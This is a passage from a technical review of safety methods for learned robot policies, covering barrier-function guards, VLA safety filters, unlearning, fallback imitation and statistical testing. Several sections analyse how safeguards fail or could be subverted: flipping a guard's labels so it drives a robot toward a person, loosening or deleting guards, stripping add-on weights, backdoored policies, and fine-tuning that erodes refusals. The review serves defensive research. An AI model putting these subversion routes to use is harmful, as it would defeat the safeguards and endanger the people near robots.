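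The guard does not change a proposed input that already satisfies the inequality. The proof does not depend on the policy's objective, so it also covers a policy with a reversed objective.

### When the model or the camera is wrong

The proof assumes that f and g describe the robot correctly. Distance alone was enough in the example because the robot could stop at once. For a vehicle that needs room to brake, a suitable barrier is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. If the guard used the car's braking distance for the loaded van from the earlier example, it would stop the van too late.

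The guard also has to know the true state, which a robot usually estimates from camera images. If the kitchen robot places the person 0.3 metres too far away, its guard allows it to come within 0.7 metres. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, proposed a stricter inequality that allows for such errors:

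$$\dot h(\hat x,u)-\epsilon\,\big(a+b\,\|u\|\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(\hat x)\big)$$

Here x̂ is the estimated state and ε is its largest possible error. The constants a and b measure how strongly an error in the state affects the two sides. In the kitchen, allowing for an error of 0.3 metres would keep the robot at an estimated distance of 1.3 metres, so that the true distance is at least 1 metre.

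Dean and colleagues tested an ordinary guard and a stricter one on a simulated Segway, whose tilt had to stay within limits. When the tilt sensor was off by a constant amount, only the stricter guard kept the Segway in the safe region. The same happened when a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the tilt from a camera. But the stricter guard needs a bound on the error in every state, and machine learning more often provides an average error. A camera system accurate to within a centimetre on average may still fail to detect somebody in dark clothing.

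### Barriers taught by ordinary users

Nobody has a formula for how close a particular person wants a robot to come with hot coffee. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, present a method called SECURE that learns the barrier from such people. It would be wrong to ask them to demonstrate real accidents, so they show *near-dangerous* states instead, for example by moving an arm as close to the stationary robot as they would ever want it. These states should surround the truly dangerous ones, so that the robot cannot reach the second without passing through the first. A network h then learns to minimise

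$$\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{safe}}\max\big(-h(s),0\big)+\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{near-dangerous}}\max\big(h(s),0\big)$$

which pushes h above zero for the safe states and below zero for the others. While the robot is working, the guard samples several actions from the policy, predicts the state to which each would lead, and discards those that violate the barrier inequality. It carries out the average of the rest if that is safe too, and otherwise the safe action nearest to the average.

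In a simple simulation with a known correct barrier, the network trained on 1,600 labelled states and recognised 95.9% of unsafe states, misclassifying the rest, about one in 25, as safe. In harder tasks, the researchers compared the guarded robot with one trained by AIRL, a method that learns a reward from demonstrations. When a simulated car had to drive among 16 others, the car trained by AIRL got into danger in 75.4% of runs and the car using SECURE in 4.2%, with similar success rates. When a simulated arm pushed a top-heavy block, the guard reduced the share of dangerous runs from 31.3% to zero. It also raised the success rate from 52.9% to 96.6%, because toppling the block also ruins the task.

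The researchers then had a real robot cut food with a knife next to a person's arm. AIRL and behaviour cloning each made contact with the arm in all ten of their trials. SECURE made no contact in its ten trials, and it completed the task in nine of them, compared with eight for AIRL and seven for behaviour cloning. Ten trials without contact don't rule out a substantial risk, because even if the true rate were one contact in ten trials, there would be about a 35% chance of seeing none in ten.

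Twelve people also taught a robot to serve coffee while they reached for a book. They gave the highest safety ratings, 35.4 out of 42, to a robot whose policy had learned from everyone's demonstrations but whose guard had learned only from their own. The differences were not statistically significant, but the combination makes sense because people largely agree on how to put down a cup and agree much less on how close it may come to their face.

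Yang and colleagues report that the guard worked well even with up to half of its labels flipped. This is hard to accept at face value because, as with preference labels, random errors in half of the data leave nothing to learn from. The guard's success must have come from something else. Their test of unbalanced data is easier to believe. The guard worked with two to four safe examples for every near-dangerous one, depending on the task, but became too permissive at higher ratios. In the Pong experiment, the ratio was 166 to 1. The researchers describe SECURE's safety as empirical, not absolute, partly because the method assumes that every state in the task demonstrations is safe. It also needs a model of how the robot moves.

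### Barriers from expert demonstrations alone

Near-dangerous examples are not always available. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (October 2025), Yang and Sibai use inverse constraint learning to infer a constraint by comparing the expert's runs with those of a controller that heads for the goal without regard for safety. They then use this constraint to label the training data for another network, the barrier.

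Yang and Sibai tested how much the inferred labels worsened performance by training an otherwise identical barrier with the true labels. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or other failure, followed by the percentage that reached the goal.

| Simulated system | Inferred labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot that can stop instantly | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
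| Balancing pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car moving at constant speed | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

On the first three systems, the inferred labels were nearly as good. On the quadrotor, which has the most complicated motion, they led to eleven times as many crashes, partly because the researchers had saved time by not retraining the barrier in every round. When they did retrain it every round, the crash rate fell to 9.3%. Two earlier methods for learning barriers from demonstrations crashed in 66% and 75% of runs.

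The results were also very sensitive to the inferred constraint's threshold score for counting a state as unsafe. The best threshold differed between systems. The researchers recommend using validation data to find it, which requires someone who already knows which validation runs were safe.

Changing a guard's threshold cannot make up for an inability to distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proves this for guards that group similar situations and make one decision per group. If a group contains both safe and unsafe situations, the guard must either block the safe ones or allow the unsafe ones. For example, a guard whose camera cannot distinguish a full pot from an empty one has to treat them alike.

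### Adding a guard to a VLA model

The guard in *VLSA* (December 2025) does not learn from its users. It is added to a finished VLA model without retraining the model. At the start of a task, a vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object the robot is most likely to hit. A detector finds this object in the camera image, and depth measurements show where it is. The guard then encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the robot's gripper in another, and uses the distance between them as its barrier. Checking an action takes 0.356 milliseconds, less than 2% of the time for each control step.

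The researchers tested it on π0.5, a widely used VLA model, in 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles near the target or in the way. The share of runs without a collision rose from 18.7% to 77.9% when the gripper could move but not turn, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it had its full range of motion. Task success also rose, from 50.9% to 68.1% in the first setting and from 57.8% to 67.5% in the second, because objects the robot knocks over often block its way.

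The proof shows that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the guard has picked the right object and both ellipsoids enclose what they should. Yet nearly a third of the runs with full motion ended in a collision. The researchers blame wrongly identified objects, inaccurate positions and parts of the obstacle that the software had discarded as noise. They add that the guard does not cover the rest of the arm.

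Two groups repeated the test in September 2026 and compared VLSA with guards that cover more of the robot. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) added the wrist and forearm and tracked moving obstacles. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covered the whole arm and anything it was holding. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision, then the percentage in which the robot completed its task. The groups counted collisions differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

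| Test | No guard | VLSA | Guard with wider coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, full motion | 82.9 / 57.8 | 31.1 / 67.5 | – |
| Agarwal, still obstacles | 83.4 / 60.0 | 30.8 / 64.9 | 27.0 / 60.3 |
| Agarwal, mostly moving obstacles | 65.6 / 62.9 | 35.7 / 62.6 | 27.3 / 61.4 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 76.9 / 49.1 | 27.0 / 68.1 | 8.8 / 55.5 |

The evidence therefore supports both VLSA's benefit and its remaining collision rate of about 30%. Wilkinson and colleagues gave VLSA the correct name of every obstacle, and collisions still occurred in 27% of runs, so misidentification cannot be the main cause. Which objects the guard covers seems to matter more. When their own guard ignored the object in the robot's grip, the robot collided in 23.3% of runs instead of 8.8%. A kitchen robot's guard would therefore need to protect people from the pot it carries as well as from its gripper.

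The wider guard completed fewer tasks than VLSA overall, but nearly as many without a collision (52.1%, compared with 54.4% for VLSA). Most of VLSA's advantage in task success therefore came from runs in which the robot also hit something.

Agarwal also tried to find out where the guard fails. In one condition with a moving obstacle, a guard given the obstacle's exact shape and motion still had a collision rate of 18.4%. Estimating the shape from images raised the rate to 20.2%, and tracking the motion by camera raised it to 22.4%. When the obstacle's position was measured only at the start, the rate was 30.3%. On a real arm, the guard reduced contact with the obstacle from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16, but completed placements also fell from 13 to 11.

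### A policy in unfamiliar territory

A guard changes where the robot goes, and the policy may perform poorly there. VLSA sometimes lifted the arm over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the VLA model's training data, and the policy then behaved erratically and never resumed its task. In the tests by Wilkinson and colleagues, the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the guard prevented it from touching. With Agarwal's arm guard, the share of runs that were safe but unsuccessful rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

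This creates a temptation to loosen the guard or switch it off, so improving the policy can also improve safety. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) trains the policy on demonstrations that complete each task along several different paths, so that it can continue after a detour. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains the policy with the guard in place, so the policy learns to avoid needless interventions. A policy trained this way may be less careful without the guard. Even the Pong agent, which received a penalty for every blocked action, attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes.

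### What reversal would take

With a working guard, reversing the policy's objective is not enough to make the robot cause harm, but it does put more demand on the guard. An ordinary policy spends most of its time well away from danger, where a guard that misjudges one unsafe state in 25 will seldom have to classify a difficult case. A reversed policy would head for the edge of the safe region on every run and, if it was still learning, would return to wherever the guard had failed. Apart from the Pong test, the experiments described here used policies with their intended objectives, so their collision rates are weak evidence of how the guards would perform against a reversed policy.

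If no action satisfies Agarwal's inequalities, the robot takes the policy's original action. That may be tolerable when the policy's goal is harmless, but a reversed policy would then act unchecked in states where every option is already bad. Stopping or backing away from the hazard would usually be a better default.

Somebody who wants to reverse the robot's safety constraints must also deal with the guard, and its labels are an obvious target. As with a learned cost, exchanging SECURE's safe and near-dangerous labels changes the sign of h. At 1.5 metres from the person, the kitchen robot's barrier would change from 0.5 to −0.5, and the inequality would require the robot to approach at 1 m/s or faster. This is worse than a guard that fails to intervene, because the mechanism that normally brings the robot back to safety would drive it towards the person even if its policy were well-behaved.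 A classifier with a fixed fallback is less dangerous. With its labels exchanged, it would block safe actions and allow harmful ones, so a robot that proposed only safe actions would mostly stand still.

Loosening the guard's threshold erodes its protection. If the threshold is lenient enough, the guard approves every action, and the robot is only as safe as its policy. The same is true if somebody deletes the guard or if it monitors the wrong object. In six of Agarwal's 624 runs with one type of moving obstacle, a plausible but wrong name led the guard to protect a different object. These errors were too rare to show up in the average collision rate. If the policy were also reversed, any of these changes would leave nothing to prevent harm.

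These parts are easier to protect than the weights of a large policy. A guard can be small, it doesn't have to change when developers retrain the policy, and engineers can sometimes formally verify a learned barrier. It could also run on a separate processor that the people who update the policy cannot modify. If the guard and the policy share a computer and a password, one intruder can reverse one and remove the other.

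## Copied behaviour, and what retraining does to it

If a robot has no guard, its safety depends entirely on its policy. A policy trained by behaviour cloning is cautious only because it copies what careful people did in the demonstrations. It has no reward function, cost function or constraint, so nobody can reverse its behaviour by changing the sign of an objective. But the caution can fail when the robot drifts into situations the demonstrations didn't cover, and later training can overwrite it.

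### What the training minimises

In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues give the usual loss for behaviour cloning as

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{(\tau,\ell)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{\le t},\ell)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and 𝒟 for the collection of demonstrations τ, each with a written instruction ℓ. The recorded action at step t is a_t, and o_≤t is everything the robot had observed by then. The loss is small when the network gives the recorded actions a high probability. Some networks instead output the movement as a list of numbers, and training minimises the distance between the predicted and recorded movements.

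Neither version distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Suppose every demonstrator turns left at the stove, carrying the hot pot the long way to avoid a person standing on the right. The network learns to turn left, but nothing in the loss represents the person. Only the loss itself can be negated, and that would train the robot to do anything except turn left. The robot might walk into the person, but it might just as easily stand still or walk into the oven.

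### How small errors add up

A network that copies each action well can still do badly over a long task, because its own actions determine what it observes next. The classic limit on the damage appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose that, in the states an expert visits, the network picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of ε. If each step costs at most 1, then over a task of T steps

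$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost, π* the expert and π̂ the copy. T is squared because the network has T chances to make a first mistake, and after that mistake it may be in unfamiliar states, where it could act badly for the rest of the task.

At five decisions a second, the 14-second route takes 70 steps. With ε at 0.001, the limit is 4.9 extra costly steps per run. A route twice as long would raise it to 19.6. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the limit for the original route would be 0.07. Real tasks can go much better than this worst case, but for some problems the number of extra costly steps does grow with the square of the route's length in steps.

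More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program on a person's driving to steer a kart around a track it could fall off. Extra laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. A program trained to copy an expert at Super Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert had always jumped from further back and so never showed what to do right next to one. Safety demonstrations have the same gap, since a careful demonstrator carrying a pot never brings it too close to anybody and so never shows the robot how to back away.

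### Corrections in the states the robot reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The cloned network then controls the robot, while the expert gives the correct action for each state the robot reaches. A new network is trained on the original demonstrations and all the expert's answers so far, and the process repeats. In the kart game, each round added one lap of data, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. With an earlier method that also collected expert answers over several rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

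With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^{*})+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

where ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on all the states collected, and O(1) is an amount that does not grow with T. The number u is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the expert acted from then on. If the expert can put things right within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain copying. DAgger therefore helps most with mistakes that somebody could still correct, and may not help at all inside a backward reachable tube.

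The method also requires the robot to actually make mistakes, because an expert cannot comment on states the robot never reaches. Training the kitchen robot with cold water would be sensible, so that its mistakes don't scald anyone.

### Movements that vary continuously

The classic limit is based on how often the copy picks a different action from the expert, which makes sense for a game with a few buttons. But a robot's commands are continuous numbers. If the expert steers by 0.2 and the copy by 0.201, the copy is practically right, yet the step still counts as a mistake. This happens at almost every step, so ε is close to 1 and the limit gives no useful guarantee.

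Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the errors instead, and proved that they can grow exponentially. Their result holds even for a forgiving physical system, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away by itself, and for an expert whose actions vary smoothly with the state. They constructed a family of such problems in which any smooth, deterministic copy has, for at least one member of the family, an expected extra cost of at least

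$$C\,\min\Big\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^{2}}\Big\}$$

H is the number of steps, ε_n is the error that remains after n demonstrations in the states the expert visits, and C is a constant. L and M limit how sharply the copy's actions can change from one state to the next, and the second term caps the growth. 1.05^H is about 30 at 70 steps and more than 900 at 140. The figure of 1.05 comes from the construction, not from measurements of real robots.

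The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. The expert's way of steadying one of them would destabilise the other. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both, since disturbances die away, but a learner that copied the expert closely would make one of them unstable. The result covers every method that learns only from recordings of the expert, including offline reinforcement learning.

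Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. They also found that the construction does not apply to two popular techniques: action chunking, in which the robot carries out several actions before using a new observation, and diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action step by step. In a simulation of the difficult system, a diffusion policy drifted less than plain behaviour cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. In the long run, however, all the learned policies produced larger errors than doing nothing.

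### How VLA models learn to act

VLA models learn to copy on a much larger scale. As Li and colleagues describe it, the visual and language parts first train on pictures and text from the internet, and then the whole model trains on robot demonstrations with the loss above. One widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, has about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Some models produce an action as a series of symbols, as a language model produces words. Others directly output the numbers that specify an action, or shape them from random noise, often for several actions at a time.

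These models can perform dozens of tasks on request, so their owners may want to prohibit one. The obvious method is more training, but this can go wrong. In the stove test described at the beginning, policies that never started a prohibited task still finished it after another policy had started it.

### Taking over halfway

Liu and colleagues ran that test on 11 simulated tasks in three groups, such as putting a bowl on a plate or groceries in a basket. The original policy, OpenVLA-OFT, began each task. A policy trained to avoid the task then took over, either ten control steps after the gripper first received the command to close or halfway between that point and completion. The researchers counted how often the robot still completed the task and how often it dropped an object or something fell. They also counted runs in which the arm's commands reached the controller's limits on at least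 5% of steps.

The table gives percentages averaged over the three groups. The last column is the success rate on tasks the robot was still supposed to do.

| Training | Completed from the start | Completed after takeover | Falls and drops | Commands at limits | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 98.1 | 99.7 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 95.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
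| Gradient ascent, plus copying other tasks | 0.0 | 11.7 | 27.5 | 99.4 | 40.4 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 1.5 | 31.9 | 19.9 | 46.9 | 95.9 |
| Scrambled internal signals (RMU) | 39.9 | 50.6 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| Returning the arm home | 0.2 | 11.6 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 87.8 |
| Holding still (SAFI) | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.6 |

Negative preference optimisation treats the recorded action as the rejected option in a preference. When tested from the start, the robot almost never does the prohibited task and does the others as well as before, but after a takeover it completes the prohibited task in almost a third of runs.

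The policy that returned the arm home shows why this happens. It completed few tasks after a takeover, but it turned on the stove in 97.5% of early takeovers and all later ones. Its training examples for the stove had interrupted the task before the robot touched the knob, typically at an earlier point than the later takeovers. As with the jump in the Mario example, the policy had learned to refuse in states that came before the ones where it now needed to.

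### Pushing away from a learned action

Gradient ascent is the closest thing to a reversed objective in behaviour cloning. It adjusts the weights to increase the distance between the predicted and recorded movements, which ordinary training reduces. As the table shows, it cut completion from 99.7% to 12.2%, but every run had commands at their limits and the robot could no longer do any other task.

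The commands become extreme because the loss keeps falling as the network's prediction moves away from the recorded command. Suppose the recorded sideways command is 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. Retraining raises a prediction of 0.21 and lowers a prediction of 0.19, since both changes increase the distance from 0.2. In either case, the distance grows until the arm is moving as fast as it can, in a direction that depends largely on a tiny error the network had before retraining.

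The average rate of falls and drops rose from 12.1% to 16.3%, but this average obscures a larger change. In the basket tasks, the original policy had an incident rate of 30.6%, but the item ended up in the basket in every one of those runs, presumably because the robot let go above it, as the task required. In the other two groups, gradient ascent raised the rate from 4.2% to 24.2% and from 1.7% to 5.3%.

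The opposite of a learned action is therefore not necessarily safe, even when the learned action was prohibited, nor is it necessarily aimed at causing harm. In the two groups where Liu and colleagues tracked the object the robot was holding, the object ended up an average of 63.8 cm from its position at the takeover, compared with 28.7 cm under the original policy. The objective contained no target for those movements. A kitchen robot trained this way on safe demonstrations could easily scald somebody, but it would not look for the person as a planner with a negated safety score would.

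### Teaching the robot to hold still

Liu and colleagues' own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), replaces the prohibited action with a specific alternative. It takes demonstrations of the prohibited task and relabels every one of their states with the same response, which is to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. A robot that is holding a bottle therefore goes on holding it. The network then trains on these relabelled demonstrations together with ordinary demonstrations of the other tasks:

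$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\text{prohibited}}\,\big|\hat A_\theta(x)-\bar A\big|+\mathbb E_{\text{other}}\,\big|\hat A_\theta(x)-A\big|$$

Here x is the robot's observation and its instruction, and Â is the chunk of eight actions the network predicts. A is the demonstrated chunk, Ā is the holding response, and the bars stand for the average absolute difference. Training took 300 updates, or about 12 minutes for each prohibited task.

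Both halves of the loss are necessary. In the bowl and basket tasks, a network trained only to hold still lost every other skill, while one trained only on the other tasks still completed the prohibited task almost every time.

Which states the training covers also matters. When Liu and colleagues taught the holding response only in states before the gripper closed, the robot never completed the prohibited task when it began from the start, but it did so in 100% and 98.7% of takeovers in the two groups they tested. When they spread the same number of examples over the whole task, the rate after takeover fell to 0.6% in both groups. The demonstrations already contained the states that mattered, so the robot didn't have to make mistakes first, as it would have with DAgger.

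SAFI also worked on a policy with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody had trained into it. When the robot saw a certain box, it moved the box to a place the attacker had chosen, and the attack was completed in 87.5% of takeovers. SAFI reduced that rate to zero without a recorded incident, although RMU did equally well here.

The absence of incidents partly reflects how Liu and colleagues chose the tasks. Before training, they had a simple program hold the arm still in the takeover states, and they used only tasks in which this prevented completion and caused no incident. This sensible precaution limits the method to situations where holding still is already known to be safe. A robot leaning over a person with a hot pot would need to move away, and one supporting an unstable object might have to put it down. Liu and colleagues leave such responses to future work. They tested only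 one VLA model, in simulation, with one training run per task, and a few hundred runs without an incident do not rule out a small risk.

The learned response did not keep the robot perfectly still. In one task, the robot had to avoid putting a bowl on a plate after a takeover halfway through. It still put the bowl on the plate in 27.5% of runs, and in 37.5% when the researchers doubled the observation time. By the end of the longer period, the gripper was touching the bowl in only 32.5% of runs. The simple program kept its grip and never put the bowl on the plate. If a policy can recognise that it should stop, it may be safer to have a fixed program hold the robot still, as a guard's fallback would.

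### Removing an unsafe behaviour

Sometimes no replacement action is available, and a developer just wants the robot to lose a behaviour. Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, adapted *unlearning*, a family of methods for removing the influence of particular training data, to VLA models. Their method minimises

$$L_{\text{actions}}+a\,L_{\text{vision}}-b\,L_{\text{forget}}-c\,L_{\text{change}}$$

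where a, b and c set how much each term counts. The forget term is gradient ascent on the unwanted behaviour, and the change term pushes the model's response to the same inputs away from what it used to be. The two positive terms keep the model close to its original actions and its original way of seeing in situations where nothing should change, including some that closely resemble the unwanted ones. Training changes the visual part first, then the layer that connects vision to language, and finally the part that chooses actions. Changing only one of the three left more unsafe behaviour.

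They tested it on OpenVLA, a model with seven billion weights, using recordings from Open X-Embodiment. In the table, lost accuracy is the drop in how often the model predicted the right action in situations where its behaviour should not have changed. The last column gives the unsafe rate after *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer.

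| Method | Unsafe behaviour | Task success | Lost accuracy elsewhere | Unsafe after 4-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5% | 40% | 45 points | 16% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 8% | 74% | 23 points | 13% |
| VLA-Forget | 5% | 78% | 21 points | 8% |

VLA-Forget has the best combination of results, but its 21-point loss of accuracy on actions that were supposed to stay the same is substantial. The results do not include the original model's task success, so it is unclear how much of that the robot lost. When Ranjan and Polyzou strengthened the unlearning by making each update to the weights ten times larger, unsafe behaviour fell from 5% to 3% and task success from 78% to 62%. The last column shows that quantisation, which is routine before a model goes onto a robot and involves no new data, brought back some of the behaviour that each method had removed.

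VLA-Forget did worse in the takeover test. Liu and colleagues adapted it to their own model, which then completed the prohibited task in 0.4% of runs from the start and 30.9% after a takeover. Falls and drops occurred in 20.3% of runs, and success on other tasks fell to 72.9%. These results may be unfair to the original method, because the adapted version behaved differently after they saved and reloaded it. Their model also outputs numbers, which gradient ascent can drive to their limits, while OpenVLA chooses among symbols.

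Another approach is to try to subtract a skill from a model's weights instead of training the model to forget it. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded how the weights changed when a model learned a single skill, then subtracted that change from a model with ten skills. Five of the ten skills almost disappeared when subtracted, while the model's other skills survived to some extent. Two skills were unaffected by their own subtraction, a third still succeeded in 30% of runs, and subtracting either of the remaining two made the whole model collapse. When the researchers retested the five successes from new starting positions, the removed skill's success rate stayed at zero, but the other skills kept only 52% of their usual success on average. Each of the five subtractions badly damaged at least one unrelated skill. As with gradient ascent, subtracting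 what the robot had learned made it fail at the skill rather than perform an opposite one.

A short retraining test by Wang and colleagues suggests that subtraction hides a skill that the model can quickly relearn. Ranjan and Polyzou leave open whether their method removes knowledge from the model or only suppresses its expression.

### Erosion by later training

A robot with a taught constraint will probably go through more training, for a new kitchen, a new gripper or a new set of chores. The clearest measurements of how this can affect safety come from language models. Training a language model on new data, even harmless data, can weaken its refusals, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) found the greatest damage in the middle and later layers of the network.

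*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* measured what happens when the new data are harmful. The researchers trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that reads pictures and text, on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. They then asked it ordinary questions about unrelated pictures. Another model rated each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average score rose from 1.4 before training to 70.7 afterwards. Questions without pictures gave a score of only 41.2, so a text-only test would have missed much of the change.

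This goes beyond erosion, because the questions were harmless and a model that had merely stopped refusing would have answered them normally. This model had learned to produce harm by copying it. When only a tenth of the training data were harmful, the score was reportedly 39.1. However, the paper gives the same score and margin of error for a different experiment, in which all the data were harmful but training could change fewer weights, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

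Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples reduced the score from 70.7 to 40.8. Steering, which subtracts the average difference between the harmful model and the original from the network's internal signals, reduced it to 50.4 at best. Adding the difference made the model less safe, raising the score to 79.2.

The model never moved a robot, and these results may not transfer to models that output movements. One reason is that safety learned in words may not affect a robot's actions in the first place. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model refused 78.0% of harmful requests when it had to answer a question, but only 9.7% when it had to locate something in the picture, which is closer to what a robot does. Training on refusals in both formats raised the refusal rate on the locating task to 96.5%. The remaining failures mostly involved harm to property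 or to the robot itself.

Robot training can also erase much of what a model could do before. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) describes a model whose score on questions about which objects are in a picture fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. Guessing yes or no would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The most common effective remedy, according to *Actions as Language* (2025), is to mix ordinary pictures and text into the robot data, though the right mixture is hard to find. In the *TwinBrainVLA* experiment, an equal mixture did not prevent the loss.

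Learned movements are just as easy to overwrite. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a simulated robot learned a set of new tasks with 93% success, while its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%. Practising the earlier tasks alongside the new ones helped, but when the robot's body had also changed, this practice raised success on the earlier tasks only from 21.4% to 36.0%. A holding response like SAFI's is also a learned movement stored in the same kind of weights, so it seems likely to fade too. The caution that SafeVLA and ShieldVLA build into their policies is no better protected. But none of these experiments trained a robot to respect a constraint, gave it harmless new tasks and then counted the harm, so the size of the effect is unknown.

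Until somebody measures how long a taught constraint lasts, the safest assumption is that it lasts only as long as its examples stay in the training data. Developers would need to keep the holding demonstrations, include them in every later round of training, and then repeat both the takeover test and the test from the start.

### Making a copying robot harmful

Someone could deliberately undo the lesson in several ways. Ranjan and Polyzou store their changes in small add-on sets of weights, which a developer can remove if the robot starts to malfunction. Anyone else with access to the files could remove them too, and the unsafe behaviour would return without any training. Ranjan and Polyzou also acknowledge that unlearning could suppress a safety constraint as easily as an unsafe habit. An attacker would only have to put the cautious behaviour in the set of things to forget.

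All this erodes the copied behaviour. To make a copying robot seek harm, an attacker would have to record new demonstrations or relabel old ones so that the robot heads for the person. That takes more work than changing a sign, and the attacker has to know what the harmful movement looks like.

A robot controlled by a VLA model may carry out a hazardous task when instructed to, even if it was trained only on safe ones. *HazardArena* (2026) trained a real robot arm on safe tasks, then gave it instructions for hazardous tasks that needed similar movements, such as mixing cleaning products. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. Adding demonstrations of refusal cut the hazardous completion rate to 0.4% without reducing the safe one. The paper warns that a low completion rate does not prove that the robot understood the danger, since it may have started the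 hazardous task and failed.

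## Testing and verifying a taught constraint

A developer who has taught a robot to keep hot pots away from people needs evidence that the lesson worked. Trial runs are the simplest evidence, but each one covers only one situation. Statistical bounds and questions about the robot's preferences can cover more. A formal proof can cover every state in a mathematical model of the robot, but how well it applies to the real robot depends on how accurate the model is.

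### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails in any one run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A robot with a failure rate above this bound would complete the same trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

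| Runs, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The robot that cut food beside a person's arm in ten trials without touching it could therefore still make contact in up to a quarter of runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

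If each run takes a minute, including the time to refill the pot, 30,000 runs take 500 hours. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. At that rate, a robot that carries three pots a day would have an accident about once in nine years, so 10,000 robots would have about three accidents a day.

The bound also applies only to the range of situations from which the runs came. Suppose that in one run out of 1,000 the person steps backwards into the robot's path, and the robot always hits them. There is a 74% chance that 300 ordinary runs would never include this situation. If the developer instead started every run at the moment the person stepped back, the first run would reveal the fault. If a different robot completed all 300 of these runs without a collision, its failure rate in that situation would be at most about 1%, and the situation would add at most about 1 in 100,000 to its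 overall failure rate. Establishing the same limit with ordinary runs would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

Choosing difficult starting points works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. The takeover test used such starting points and exposed policies that had seemed perfectly safe when they began the task themselves. If every trial also uses the same kitchen, pot and lighting, 300 near-copies of one trial provide much less information than 300 independent trials. Simulators make it easy to run many trials, but the bound then applies only to the simulated robot.

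### When a familiar action becomes dangerous

Ordinary trials miss situations in which the surroundings make a familiar movement harmful. *HazardArena* tests these with pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or into an electrical socket. If a robot completes the safe task but not the hazardous one, the difference is unlikely to be due to a lack of skill.

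The full collection has 51 hazardous scenarios in seven categories, including fire, chemicals, privacy and harm to people. The main experiment used ten pairs and four VLA models. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe versions, then ran up to 150 safe and 150 hazardous trials per task in a simulator. They also recorded how often the robot came to the brink of harm, meaning that its gripper or the object reached a position where the robot was about to complete the hazardous task. The table gives percentages averaged over the ten tasks.

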